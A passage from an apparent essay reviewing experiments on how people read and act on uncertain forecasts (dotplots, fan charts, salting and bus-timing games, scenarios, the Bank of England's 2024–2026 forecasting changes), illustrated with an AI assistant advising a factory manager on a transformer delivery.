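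In *Experiencing statistical information improves children's and adults' inferences*, Schulze and Hertwig (2022) measured how large the benefit can be. They gave 100 adults and 100 children aged 8 to 11 two kinds of problem. Bayesian problems required reasoning from an effect back to its cause, and conjunction problems tested whether people realised that two things together can't be more common than either one alone. Half of each group read a description with probabilities. For the other half, an experimenter shuffled a deck with one card per case and dealt the cards one at a time into piles.

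| Problems solved | Description | Cards |
|---|---|---|
| Adults, Bayesian | 18% | 79% |
| Children, Bayesian | 3% | 53% |
| Adults, conjunction | 48% | 95% |
| Children, conjunction | 19% | 84% |

Children given cards did better than adults given descriptions, but the people with cards had several advantages besides experience. The deck matched the stated frequencies exactly, so there was no sampling error. All the cards stayed on the table, already sorted, so people could count them. In effect, they had natural frequencies, which help even in print, while the comparison group had probabilities. An experimenter also sat with the adults who used cards, while the other adults worked alone.

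An AI assistant could easily write a small simulator for the transformer forecast that draws one delivery date each time the manager presses a button. The manager would face the same sampling error as with the animation unless the program also kept a sorted record of the draws, as Schulze and Hertwig's table of cards did. In a record of 1,000 draws, the manager could count about 23 deliveries after week 52.

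### Fan charts, box plots and speedometers

Central banks have long published fan charts, but few experiments have compared them with the alternatives. In the Bank of England working paper *Anchors aweigh?*, McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026) tested six formats on 300 people representative of the British public and 75 experts, including economics PhD students, financial journalists and central bank staff. Each chart forecast inflation in an imaginary economy for the next three periods, and all but the speedometer also showed inflation for the previous eight. The researchers created five data sets and paired them with the formats at random, so that no format would benefit from an easier forecast. About 150 members of the public saw each format, and correct answers earned a small bonus.

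The dot plot in this study shows the point forecasts of nine forecasters, one dot each, like the charts the US Federal Reserve publishes. It is not a quantile dotplot. The speedometer is a dial whose needle points to the most likely value, with the probabilities of several ranges printed around it. The table gives McMahon and colleagues' estimates, adjusted for differences between participants.

| Format | Uncertainty shown | Public: found the central value | Public: right probability for a range | Experts: right probability for a range | Public: ease of understanding (1–7) |
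|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point forecast | None | 80% | Under 1% | 0% | 5.2 |
| Fan chart | 70% and 90% bands | 79% | 50% | 80% | 4.4 |
| Range | Limits of a 99% interval | 81% | 17% | 6% | 4.0 |
| Dot plot | Disagreement between forecasters | 78% | Under 1% | 0% | 4.2 |
| Box plot | 50% box, whiskers to 99% | 74% | 42% | 29% | 3.9 |
| Speedometer | Probabilities of several ranges | 86% | 42% | 65% | 3.5 |

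How well participants could find the central value did not differ statistically significantly between formats. The formats differed much more when participants had to say how likely inflation was to fall within a given range in the third period. Participants chose from 0%, 1–24%, 25–49%, 50–74%, 75–99% and 100%, or answered that they couldn't tell or didn't know.

The zeros for point forecasts and dot plots are partly due to the scoring. Neither chart contains enough information to work out a probability, and nearly all the experts correctly answered that they couldn't tell, but they still scored zero. More than three quarters of the public mistakenly gave a specific probability. Half the public correctly said they couldn't tell how much uncertainty a point forecast showed, but the rest thought it showed little, and many also took the dot plot to mean that uncertainty was low.

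The meaning of the results depends on which ranges the researchers asked about. If the question about the fan chart used the limits of the 70% band, people only had to find the number in the caption, and the experiment tested an anticipated question. Appendix A of the paper gives only a template for the question, "between X% and Y%". The right answer varied with the format but not with the data, so McMahon and colleagues may have matched the ranges to the bands on each chart. The results for the plain range suggest that they didn't always do so. Experts would easily have recognised the 99% interval on the chart, but only 6% of them answered correctly.

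The 50% for fan charts isn't impressive in either case. If the ranges matched the bands, half the public failed to find a stated probability. If they didn't, half the public couldn't place the probability within the right 25-point band, and even the right band would be far too coarse for a decision that depends on whether a chance is above or below 5%. The experiment also didn't include questions about outcomes outside the widest band, so it provides no evidence about tails.

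With fan charts, 68% of the public understood that outcomes near the central forecast were more likely than outcomes further away, compared with 60% for the plain range and 54% for the point forecast. An assistant that replaced a plain range with a fan chart's shaded bands might therefore keep some people from thinking that every value in the range is equally likely.

McMahon and colleagues conclude that fan charts performed best overall, but people read speedometers just as accurately. On a score that weights finding the central value and understanding the uncertainty equally, the public scored 0.73 with speedometers and 0.71 with fan charts, while experts scored 0.88 and 0.89. Speedometers ranked lower overall because both groups rated them the hardest to understand. The paper's summary labels this rating "liked", although the question was about understanding. For an assistant, people's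 dislike of a chart matters if it stops them from looking at it, but it isn't evidence that they would misread it.

### Chances too small to count

A chart with 20 dots can't represent a 2% chance. The last dot in our plot is at the 97.5% quantile, so any outcome with a chance below 2.5% has no dot. The transformer has a 2.3% chance of taking more than 52 weeks, but a manager counting dots would put that chance at zero. The chart could thus encourage the same mistake as a range whose ends look like limits, and a manager facing ruin after a year without a transformer might be very confident that the wait won't be that long.

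The simplest remedy is to use more dots. With 100 dots, eight lie beyond week 40 and two beyond week 52, which is correct to the nearest percentage point. In Kay and colleagues' experiment, people's estimates were less consistent with the larger number of dots. But that result combines all their questions, and they note that the dots in the tail of a 100-dot plot are often still easy to count, even when the number in the middle is overwhelming. An assistant could therefore use 20 dots for a question about the generator's return in week 26 and 100 for a question about a year's delay, if it knew which the manager would ask. If it didn't, 100 dots would be the safer choice when a long delay might ruin the manager.

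The assistant could also magnify the tail by drawing, next to the main chart, a second set of 20 dots for only those deliveries that take more than 40 weeks. Six of the 20 would lie beyond week 52, so the manager could see that a transformer that hasn't arrived after 40 weeks has about a 30% chance of taking more than 52. The manager could then work out the overall chance of a delivery taking more than 52 weeks, which is 30% of the 8% chance of it taking more than 40, or 2.4%. None of these experiments tested such a chart, and some readers would probably mistake the 30% for the overall chance.

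An animation has no fixed lower limit on the probabilities it can show, but a rare outcome may not appear while the manager is watching. Hullman and colleagues found that the animation's error was smallest for the event with a chance of about 0%, but violin plots did equally well there. They had expected animations to work well for very rare events because viewers easily notice an unusual frame, but their results don't clearly support this.

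Interactive charts could avoid the need to count dots. Kay and colleagues built a prototype "risk slider", which moves the point forecast to match the risk a person is willing to take, but they didn't test it. A slider could also work in reverse, so that the manager drags a line to week 52 and sees "2.3%" beside it, or to any other week that becomes important later. This would give the exact probability for any threshold without the manager having to judge areas, but only in the interactive version. If the manager forwards the forecast to the insurer as a picture, the insurer can only count the dots, so the picture should include the 2.3% in writing.

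## Do people decide better when they see the distribution?

If a manager reads 10% off a dotplot instead of 7.8%, the error does no harm when the factory has $1 million at stake, because renting a standby transformer is worthwhile at any probability above 5%. Another manager might read the chart perfectly and still make the wrong choice. Researchers therefore need to score people's choices to find out whether a format is useful, but they seldom do. *Decoupling Judgment and Decision Making* (Oral, Dragicevic and colleagues, 2023) cites a review in which only 6% of quantitative evaluations of charting tools for decision support included a decision.

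### Salting the roads

In *A Laboratory Study of the Benefits of Including Uncertainty Information* (2006), Roulston, Bolton and colleagues had 51 students run a company that salts roads. Each student began a 30-night month with 30,000 tokens, and salting cost 1,000 a night. If the temperature fell below freezing on a night without salt, the city charged a penalty, which ranged from 2,000 tokens on Saturdays to 10,000 on Wednesdays, depending on how many people would need the roads the next morning. Salting was worthwhile on a Wednesday if the chance of freezing exceeded 10%, but on a Saturday only if it exceeded 50%. The students played three months and received a dollar for every 1,000 tokens they had left at the end of one month, picked at random.

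Everyone saw a point forecast of the overnight low. The first group knew only that the error would vary from night to night and average about 2°F. The second group also saw each night's standard error, and the temperature had a two-thirds chance of being within that distance of the forecast. The third group saw both the standard error and the chance of freezing. Expected profit in the table is the average profit over all the temperatures that could have followed the forecast, so it measures the quality of the decisions regardless of luck.

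| What students saw | Expected profit (tokens) | Actual profit (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Point forecast | 14,180 | 14,530 |
| Point forecast and standard error | 15,590 | 14,530 |
| Point forecast, standard error and chance of freezing | 15,840 | 14,690 |

Students who knew the forecast's standard error made decisions with about 10% to 12% higher expected profit, and the variance of their profits, which Roulston and colleagues used as a measure of risk, was around 30% lower. Their actual profits were hardly any higher, because all the students faced the same 90 nights, and in the weather on those nights the better decisions happened to earn little more.

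The gain was modest partly because the point forecast was usually enough. Roulston and colleagues compared the best strategy with a simple rule of salting whenever the point forecast was within 2°F of freezing. The two would have differed on only 11 of the 90 nights, six of them in the first month, when the standard error helped most.

Adding the chance of freezing made no statistically significant difference for students who already had the standard error, though with only 15 and 19 students in the two groups, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit. The result is still encouraging for an advisor who doesn't know what the decision maker will ask, because a standard error helps with any threshold, while the chance of freezing helps with only one. However, the temperatures followed a normal curve, and a standard error would be less useful for a skewed forecast such as the one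 for the transformer.

Joslyn and LeClerc ran similar paid experiments with weather forecasts and also found that people made more economical decisions when they saw the uncertainty. They reported in 2012 that seeing the uncertainty also reduced the effects of forecast errors.

### Catching the bus

Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, compared more formats. They recruited 408 people online, who each made 40 decisions about when to arrive at a bus stop, with a slightly different forecast each time. Each person had one of three payoff schemes, based on a survey of ten bus riders. In one scheme, people were at a festival and wanted to go home. They earned 14 coins for each minute at the festival or at home, and lost 14 for each minute at the stop. Anyone who missed the bus had to wait for a later one.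 After every decision, people learned when the bus had come and how many coins they had won or lost. The coins counted towards a cash bonus.

Each person used one of ten displays throughout. The simplest gave only the most likely arrival time. Three were sentences, each giving a time and the chance (60%, 85% or 99%) that the bus would come then or later. The rest were an interval plot, density plots with and without an interval, dotplots with 20 and 50 dots, and a cumulative plot turned upside down to show the chance of still catching the bus.

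Fernandes and colleagues scored each decision's expected payoff as a percentage of the highest possible. By the last decision, people shown 50 dots averaged 97%, which was 5 percentage points more than people shown only the most likely time, with a plausible range of 2 to 8 points. The dot group's decisions were also more consistent, with a standard deviation of about 3 points compared with 7. Cumulative plots did nearly as well as the dots, and better than density or interval plots, which people often assume are easier to understand.

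Decisions improved by about 5 points over the session with the best displays. People who saw 50 dots must therefore have started at roughly 92%, which is where people without uncertainty information finished. A manager who orders one transformer doesn't get 40 attempts to improve. An AI assistant could let the manager practise on simulated orders first, but this experiment doesn't show whether that would help with a real order.

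Sentences that stated a 60% or 99% probability worked almost as well as the 20-dot plot, but people who read the 85% sentence barely improved and did little better than those without uncertainty information. Fernandes and colleagues suspect that people treated 85% as nearly certain. They also argue that a sentence with one probability can't be adapted to a new situation. Someone going to an important meeting may want a 99% chance of catching the bus, but 85% may be enough for lunch with friends.

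### The bus experiment against a fairer baseline

A score of 97% is less impressive than it sounds, because Wu and colleagues found that people could have scored almost as well without looking at the display. They calculated the payoff for someone who picks the best number of minutes to wait before arriving at the stop and uses it every time. The last column shows how much more than this a perfect user of the forecast would earn per decision.

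| Scheme | Coins per minute before leaving | Coins per minute at the destination | Coins per minute of waiting | Best fixed action, as a share of the optimum | Value of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brunch | 8 | 14 | −14 | 92.1% | 93 coins |
| Festival | 14 | 14 | −14 | 90.1% | 85 coins |
| Museum | 8 | 17 | −17 | 96.4% | 69 coins |

Nobody told the participants the best fixed action, but they had 40 rounds of feedback in which to find a good one. They also had little reason to study the display. Someone who used it perfectly would have earned between 4 cents and just under 30 cents more over the whole session than someone who never looked at it, which is less than 10% of their pay.

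Wu and colleagues then estimated how much people earned over all 40 decisions, separately for each scheme. The 50-dot plot ranked fourth, fourth and eighth out of ten, and the cumulative plot ranked sixth, fifth and second. The sentence with 60% ranked first for brunch and the festival, and the sentence with 85%, which had come last in the original analysis, ranked first for the museum.

This new ranking isn't reliable either. Wu and colleagues could not exactly reproduce the payoffs in the original analysis. Their figures were within 100 coins of the original ones, but the forecast itself is worth less than 100 coins. They also averaged over all the decisions, whereas Fernandes and colleagues ranked the displays by the last one. This difference doesn't explain the disagreement, because the 50-dot plot was ahead from the start in the original analysis, not just after people had learned to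 use it.

People did use the forecasts. In the brunch and festival schemes, they earned more than the best fixed action would have earned with every display, including the one that showed only the most likely time. The same was true in the museum scheme for every display except the interval plot. It is much less certain that a plot of 50 dots leads to better decisions than a well-chosen sentence does.

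The point about sentences also holds, though for a different reason. Wu and colleagues found that an ideal reader of the 85% sentence would lose less than 2% of the forecast's value, compared with up to 7% for the 99% sentence. The 85% sentence therefore contained nearly everything people needed, so they must have used it badly to do as poorly as they did in the original analysis. Both analyses suggest that the best probability to state varies, but they disagree about which probability suits which decision. Since researchers can't settle this even for a bus ride, an assistant is unlikely to guess the right probability for a manager whose payoffs it doesn't know.

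Wu and colleagues also examined why people lost money. In most cases, people's choices reflected more than 60% of the useful information, and the larger problem was using it to choose a good arrival time. People did this best with cumulative plots and worst with interval plots. An assistant might therefore help more by working through the decision with the manager than by improving the chart.

### Reading a probability and acting on it

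Someone who reads a probability correctly doesn't necessarily choose well, as *Behavioral Study of Dashboard Mechanisms* (2025) notes in a discussion of earlier research. Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020) tested both skills in *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*. Their 622 participants managed an imaginary sports team with a 50% chance of winning an award of $3.17 million. They could pay $1 million for a new player, which was worthwhile if the player raised the chance of winning above about 81.5%. Charts showed the points the team might score with and without the player. In each round, participants decided whether to pay and estimated how many times out of 100 the team would score more with the player than without.

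The estimates were off by an average of 8.6 percentage points with dotplots, 12.4 with density plots, 14.0 with animations of random outcomes and 14.8 with 95% intervals. Participants underestimated the player's benefit with every display.

The displays ranked differently for decisions. When the distributions were narrow, people made the least biased choices with density plots, or with dotplots that had a line marking the mean. When the distributions were wide, people bought the player too readily with every display, on average when the chance of winning was still about 9.5 percentage points too low. Density plots and intervals, both without a mean line, led to the least bias in this case. But people who saw dotplots were slightly more sensitive to differences between good and mediocre players.

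A common shortcut helps explain the bias. Of 442 people who described their method, 62% judged by how far apart the two distributions were and didn't mention their widths. A manager comparing two transformer suppliers could make the same mistake by looking only at the gap between their typical delivery times. Marking the mean usually made decisions slightly worse, by around 2 points, so an assistant might do better without a bold line at the point forecast.

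Kale and colleagues suggested that people may use different shortcuts for estimating and for deciding. Wu and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that people seem to have had the information but struggled to report it. An ideal reader who saw only people's estimates, and knew how often the team won after each one, would have earned much more than someone who took the estimates at face value. Like Ann with her car park, people gave the wrong numbers but told the cases apart fairly well, and their decisions were nearly as good as that knowledge allowed.

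People's estimates may have been poor partly because of the question they were asked. The decision depended on the chance of winning the award, but the researchers asked how often one score would exceed another, which is harder to read from the charts. They also paid only for good decisions, not for good estimates. An assistant that checks a manager's understanding by asking for a probability should therefore ask about the event the decision depends on, such as a wait of more than 40 weeks, and shouldn't assume that a wrong number will lead to a wrong choice.

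But a good choice is weak evidence that someone has understood the forecast. A manager who thinks the chance of a wait of more than 40 weeks is 30% will rent, which is right for the factory with $1 million at stake. For the factory that would lose only $400,000, renting pays if the chance is above 12.5%, so the same manager would advise renting there too. That advice would be wrong, because the forecast chance is below 12.5%. Kale and colleagues kept the payoffs the same, so people could do well by learning what a worthwhile player looked like. Roulston and colleagues changed the penalty from night to night, which is a better test of whether people can use a forecast for a new question.

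Oral and colleagues compared judgments and decisions directly. They asked half of their 601 participants "What is the best option?" and the other half "What do you choose?", keeping everything else the same. Participants could pick one of four options (either players or organisations that might deliver aid to war orphans) or do nothing. They had to weigh the costs and benefits against probabilities shown as dotplots, density plots or bars.

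The first experiment, with 300 people, was inconclusive, perhaps because many participants got everything right. In the second, harder experiment, people who were choosing did slightly better than people who were judging, who more often picked the option of doing nothing. Oral and colleagues call this evidence suggestive and didn't correct for testing several hypotheses. They also cite an earlier experiment on house buying that suggested the opposite.

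Both groups had to combine probabilities with costs and benefits, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether people can act on a probability they have read. It is closer to a comparison between recommending and choosing. Neither the judges nor the choosers earned more for better answers or faced the consequences of their answers.

### When the forecast comes from an AI model

In the first experiment of *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) had 445 people read descriptions of individuals and choose between two answers, such as whether a student would pass or fail a class. Some worked alone, some saw a machine-learning model's prediction, and some also saw how certain the model was. Seeing the prediction made people much more accurate. Adding the model's certainty raised accuracy slightly more, though this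 difference was only just statistically significant. It also made people's confidence a better guide to whether they were right.

In the second experiment, 600 people saw the model's certainty either as a single probability or as a distribution, on a dial with a needle or a dotplot. Accuracy was about the same in all four cases.

Distributions may still be useful. The researchers made 100 slightly altered copies of each case and recorded the probability the model gave to each copy. Their distribution showed how much the probability varied, whereas a forecast of the transformer's arrival shows how many weeks the wait might be. An ideal reader needs only one overall probability for a yes-or-no question, but may need a different probability for each deadline if the question is about weeks.

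Even the single probability has limited use in this task. Suppose the model predicts that a student will pass, with a probability of 70%. Somebody with no other knowledge should answer "pass" whether or not they see the 70%. The number can help only people who are deciding whether to overrule the model, and they saw the same information about the student that the model used.

The fair baseline is someone who always agrees with the model. Of the 148 people in the first experiment who saw the model's certainty, 141 did no better than the model. In the second experiment, 566 of 600 did no better. Seeing the certainty may only have stopped some people from overruling good predictions. It would be more useful to a manager who has information the assistant lacks, such as whether the port strike has been called off.

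Marusich and colleagues also knew the right answers, and used them to check that the model's certainty was a good guide to its accuracy before showing it to anyone. An assistant forecasting when a transformer will arrive can't check its forecast this way beforehand, and if it is overconfident, it could make decisions worse.

### Spoken forecasts and statements of confidence

AI assistants increasingly talk as well as write, and spoken forecasts seem harder to use. In *From Delays to Densities*, Stokes, Sanker and colleagues (2024) asked 109 people to decide whether to salt roads, using forecasts presented as a chart, text or synthesised speech. The text and speech gave the most likely low temperature, a range with a 50% chance of containing the low, the full range of possible lows, and whether warmer or cooler temperatures were more likely. Salting cost $1,000 of an imaginary budget and an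 untreated freeze cost $3,000, so it was best to salt when the chance of freezing was at least 33%, which corresponded to a forecast average of about 32.5°F or lower.

People who saw charts or read text began salting within about 0.15°F of the best point. People who heard the forecast waited until it was 0.4 to 0.5°F colder than that, so they took more risks. They could replay the recording but usually listened only once. Yet they rated their forecasts as more trustworthy than the other groups did, by 9% to 17% compared with the text group. People who read text decided about as well as those who saw charts but were less confident. A voice assistant that gives several numbers should therefore also show them on a screen.

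Stokes and colleagues also tried vaguer versions of each forecast. For example, the text used words such as "might" and "could potentially", and the voice slowed down and paused before numbers. These changes had no detectable effect on decisions. The stakes may have been too small for people to care about such details, since the average participant finished with a bonus of about 13 cents.

In an experiment by Fygenson and colleagues, direct statements of confidence changed people's decisions. Participants played an electricity grid operator deciding whether to cut the power before strong winds could start a fire. A chart showed them a 50% interval for wind speed, and in some rounds they also read that the forecasters had high or low confidence in it. But the outcomes that determined their bonuses followed the probabilities in the chart, so participants who wanted to earn as much as possible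 should have ignored these statements.

An assistant that adds "I have low confidence in this forecast" could cause the same problem. The manager would have to guess how much to adjust the 7.8%, and might adjust for doubts that the assistant had already included in the distribution. The assistant should include its doubts in the distribution, widening it if necessary, and tell the manager that it has done so.

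The choice of a 50% interval also mattered. The best decision was to leave the power on if the chance of dangerous wind was 25% or less, and to cut it if the chance was 50% or more. As Fygenson and colleagues point out, people who cut the power whenever the shaded band crossed the danger line would therefore have been right every time without thinking about probabilities. A good result with an interval may thus mean only that the interval suited that decision. The same band would mislead people if fires were ten times as costly.

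### How large the gains are

The gains look modest against a fair baseline. In the salting game, students who saw the standard error improved their expected profit by about 1,400 tokens, or $1.40, over a month of 30 decisions, compared with students who had only the point forecast. That comparison is fairer than one with always salting, which would have left a profit of zero.

For the bus experiment, a percentage of the optimal payoff is a poor measure of the gain, because it depends on how many coins people earn regardless of what they decide. If everyone in the brunch scheme had received another 1,000 coins per decision, the best fixed action would have risen from 92.1% to 95.7% of the optimum, although the choice would have been just as hard. A better measure is how much of the forecast's value people captured, meaning how much of the gap between the best fixed action and the optimum they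 closed. At a score of 97%, people captured about 62% of that value in the brunch scheme, 70% in the festival scheme and 17% in the museum scheme, or about half overall. These shares probably overstate the gain, because the 97% comes from the best display in the original analysis, after 39 rounds of practice.

Half the value could still be a lot of money when the stakes are higher. Advance news of a strike is worth about $34,000 to the factory with $1 million at stake, so a manager who captured half of that would save about $17,000. The manager might also try harder than the bus passengers, who were competing for a few cents.

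These experiments provide little evidence about rare disasters. The lowest threshold in either salting task was 10%, and the grid operators could ignore any chance up to 25%. No participant had to decide whether a 2.3% chance of a year without a transformer justified an expensive precaution, and a wrong answer would not have ruined any of them.

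## How can a forecast answer "what if" questions?

A manager who knows only that the transformer has an 80% chance of arriving in 11 to 37 weeks can't tell how a strike would change the wait, because the forecast could be the same for a supplier that strikes don't affect. The advisor also has to explain how the wait depends on its causes.

### Separate forecasts, trees and simulated histories

The simplest way to do this is to give a separate forecast for each condition.

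| Condition | 80% interval | More than 26 weeks | More than 40 weeks | More than 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | 25–53 weeks | 86% | 36% | 11% |
| No strike | 11–27 weeks | 11% | 0.7% | Under 0.1% |
| Overall, with a 20% chance of a strike | 11–37 weeks | 26% | 7.8% | 2.3% |

If the manager also knows the chance of a strike, s, they can combine the top two rows for any threshold:

P(more than 40 weeks) = s × 36% + (1 − s) × 0.7%

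The formula still works when news changes s, as long as the news doesn't also change the effect a strike would have. If s rises to 50%, the chance of more than 40 weeks rises to about 18%. The factory that would lose $400,000 should rent a standby transformer once that chance passes 12.5%, which happens when s passes about 33%. Its manager can decide now to rent if the chance of a strike rises above one in three. But the manager can't average the ends of the intervals in the same way. A fifth of 53 plus four fifths of 27 is 32 weeks, but the correct 90% quantile is 37.

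A probability tree adds the order in which things happen. Suppose the dockers must vote before they can strike. They have a 40% chance of voting yes, and a yes vote leads to a strike half the time.

| Vote | Strike | Chance of this branch | More than 40 weeks on this branch | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 20% | 36% | 7.3% |
| Yes | No | 20% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| No | No | 60% | 0.7% | 0.4% |

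The contributions add up to the 7.8%. If the dockers vote yes, the manager crosses out the last row and divides the remaining 7.4% by 40%, which gives about 18%. But trees grow quickly as causes are added, and ten yes-or-no causes produce 1,024 branches.

With many causes, a set of simulated histories is more practical. Each history is one complete course of events, with its causes and its outcome in the same row:

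| History | Vote | Strike | Weeks until delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | 15 |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | 43 |
| 3 | No | No | 21 |
| 4 | Yes | No | 13 |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | 31 |

To find out what a strike would do, the manager keeps only the rows with a strike and counts the late deliveries. About 200 of the 1,000 histories include a strike, and about 73 of those take more than 40 weeks. The manager can filter by any recorded cause, or by several at once, even if the advisor didn't foresee the question. The card-sorting experiment by Schulze and Hertwig suggests that untrained people can do this kind of counting well, at least when someone has already sorted the cases.

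Estimates are less precise for rare conditions because fewer histories include them. With 200 strike histories, the estimate of 36% has a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points. If a cause appears in only 10 of the 1,000 histories, the standard error for a similar chance is about 15 points. An AI assistant can reduce this error by simulating another thousand histories that all include the rare cause.

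### What scenarios add, and what they hide

A scenario describes one course of events and its outcome. For the transformer, one scenario might be that the dockers reject a pay offer in week 5, the port closes, the transformer waits in a yard abroad and the factory receives it in week 36. This shows how a strike causes a delay, which the figure "36%" does not. It also suggests what to do and when, such as booking space through another port before week 5.

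Scenarios are also useful when people can't agree on probabilities. The dockers' union and the port's owner may never agree on the chance of a strike, but they might agree on how long one would delay a ship. Risk analysts call this kind of disagreement about probabilities "deep uncertainty" and look for actions that work tolerably well in the worst case (Sarma, Hedayati and Kay, 2025, *More Forecasts, More (Decision) Problems*).

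The details that make a scenario useful can also make it seem too likely. A strike followed by a long delay can't be more probable than a long delay from any cause, yet the story with the strike is easier to imagine. In the early 1980s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked two groups of professional forecasters about a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. One group gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland together with such a break than the other gave to a break for any reason. Many adults made the same mistake in Schulze and Hertwig's conjunction problems. An assistant that tells the story of a strike should therefore put the 20% next to it.

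Readers may also mistake the middle scenario for the forecast. In the speech *Central reservations*, Taylor (2026), a member of the committee that sets British interest rates, repeats a warning about this from Charles Goodhart, a former member. The warning is plausible, but it comes from experience, not an experiment. In experiments by Sarma and colleagues, described below, people who saw several evenly spaced forecasts leaned towards the worst one instead of the middle one, although those were rival forecasts, not scenarios.

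The most serious problem is that the manager can't work out the chance of waiting more than 40 weeks from "strike: about 36 weeks; no strike: about 17 weeks". Even the full forecast for each case would only narrow that chance to between 0.7% and 36%, depending on how likely a strike is. The single figure of 36 weeks also leaves out the spread within the strike scenario, so a manager might plan for 36 weeks and overlook the one-in-three chance that the transformer will arrive after week 40 if there is a strike.

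### The Bank of England's change of course

In 2023, the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. He made 12 recommendations in April 2024, and the Bank of England (2024) promised to act on all of them. He advised the Bank to drop its fan charts, give its central forecast less emphasis and publish selected scenarios next to it. He wrote that the fan charts had "weak conceptual foundations", added little useful information and received little attention from the public (recommendations reprinted by Aikman and Barwell in *The Bernanke Review*, a collection of economists' responses).

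Bernanke explained his reasoning to members of parliament a month later, in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2024). He said that a single, very detailed forecast suggests more knowledge than anyone has. It also rests on assumptions, such as the interest rate path that markets expect, which the Bank's own policymakers may not believe. And it doesn't explain a decision because, unlike scenarios, it can't show the public what would happen if oil prices rose much further or inflation turned out to be more persistent.

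These are good arguments against publishing only a point forecast, but most of them don't apply to fan charts, which also show that the future is uncertain. Bernanke objected mainly to how the Bank made its fan charts. Barwell quotes the review as calling their construction "uncomfortably ad hoc", with little data behind changes to their width and skew. Barwell would rather the Bank had put more effort into getting the distribution right. He thinks that interest rates should depend on all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and that scenarios can illustrate the risks but can't show where the average lies.

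Other contributors to the collection also had doubts. Goodhart thought the choice of scenarios would be even more ad hoc than the fan chart, because there are so many to choose from. Aikman pointed out that people could check over the years whether inflation had fallen inside the fan's bands as often as the Bank had said it would, but that it's unclear how anyone could check a scenario. Kate Barker, who had helped to set interest rates from 2001 to 2010, agreed that the fan charts had probably outlived their usefulness. She liked that scenarios separate uncertainties that a fan chart mixes together, but she expected the Bank to face awkward questions whenever it dropped a scenario it had used before.

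In April 2026, after a war in the Middle East drove up energy prices, the Bank went further than Bernanke had suggested and published scenarios without a central forecast. The table summarises the three scenarios in the Bank of England's April *Monetary Policy Report* (2026). "Second-round effects" are the further rises in wages and prices as workers and firms respond to higher energy prices.

| Scenario | Energy prices | Second-round effects | Peak inflation | Inflation after three years |
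|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Follow the path in futures markets | None | A little over 3.5% | A little below 2% |
| B | Stay higher for longer | Modest | A little over 3.5% | Close to 2% |
| C | Rise sharply and stay high | Much stronger | Over 6% | About 2.5% |

The report's overview doesn't give probabilities for scenarios A, B and C. Taylor later said that A and B were near the middle of the distribution, while the Bank's staff had set energy prices in C at roughly the 95th percentile implied by options markets. A reader who considered the three scenarios equally likely would have given C a one-in-three chance, which was far too high.

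The scenarios also made some "what if" questions hard to answer. Energy prices and second-round effects both get worse from A to B and from B to C, so a reader can't tell how much of the extra inflation comes from each. Household saving also differs between A and B. Taylor therefore showed all nine combinations of three energy paths and three strengths of second-round effects. Energy prices explained most of the differences in the first year, while second-round effects mattered more in the second and third. He added that the combinations the scenarios left out may be unrealistic if a large energy shock is what sets off strong second-round effects.

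Taylor concluded that scenarios should complement a central forecast and its distribution, not replace them. He also suggested telling the public roughly how likely each scenario is. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report July 2026* (2026) again included a central projection, this time alongside scenarios, which is closer to Bernanke's advice. In the November *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), after energy prices had risen further, the Bank expected inflation to reach around 5% by mid-2027.

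That is well above the peak in scenario B, so anyone who took B as the forecast in April would have expected too little inflation. A central forecast would have been no better, because Taylor's reconstruction of the one the Bank would normally have published lies between A and B. Scenario C showed readers a worse outcome, but they couldn't have worked out from the three scenarios how likely 5% was. A fan chart would have given them a probability, though it might have been wrong.

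The Bank has to choose a few scenarios for millions of readers, who can't request others. An AI assistant can work out a fourth scenario when the manager asks, or change one cause while keeping the others fixed. It also has less reason than the Bank to choose between scenarios and a distribution, because it can present the distribution first and then add scenarios to explain the parts that matter.

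### When several forecasts disagree

A manager who consults three AI systems may get three distributions. In *Visual Displays for Communicating Multiple Uncertain Forecasts*, Yang, Wong-Parodi and Fischhoff tested whether to show people all the forecasts or a summary. They used ten real forecasts of COVID-19 cases that different teams had sent to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and a summary based on their medians. Two of the forecasts were unusually high. The 309 participants advised imaginary friends on whether to send an unvaccinated child back to school, given the friends' limit of 300 new cases per 100,000 people.

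| What people saw first | Average width of their 95% interval (cases) | Advised sending the child to school |
|---|---|---|
| All ten forecasts | 414 | 37.5% |
| Summary only | 256 | 49.0% |
| Both | 305 | 55.4% |

Yang and colleagues attribute the wider intervals to the two high forecasts, though only some of their statistical tests found a clear difference in width. When people who had seen one display also saw the other, the groups' estimates became similar. Their advice hardly changed, and those who had started with all ten forecasts remained the most cautious. A second experiment involved 316 people and a decision about flu vaccination. Sorting the forecasts by width led people to give wider intervals, but this difference also disappeared once they saw the summary. Yang and colleagues recommend showing both displays from the start. Neither experiment tested whether anyone's advice was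 good, so the results are stronger evidence that the choice of display matters than evidence of which display is best.

Sarma and colleagues studied people's decisions by asking participants to imagine that they managed Red Cross aid to farms in Peru. Participants could spend $1,000 on blankets to protect alpacas from a cold night. A freeze without blankets cost $5,000, so with a single forecast, sending blankets was the best choice when the chance of freezing was at least 20%. In the first experiment, 156 people saw either seven evenly spaced forecasts, drawn as cumulative plots, or a shaded area showing only the outer limits of the seven.

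Sarma and colleagues estimated that, with both displays, people gave about three quarters of the weight to the worst forecast and the rest to the best. But people sent blankets only when this weighted chance of freezing passed about 31%, not 20%. If the forecasts ranged from 5% to 25%, for example, the typical person would have treated the chance as 20% and sent nothing. People were therefore cautious about which forecast to believe but not about when to act, and many who called themselves careful waited for a chance of 30% or 40%.

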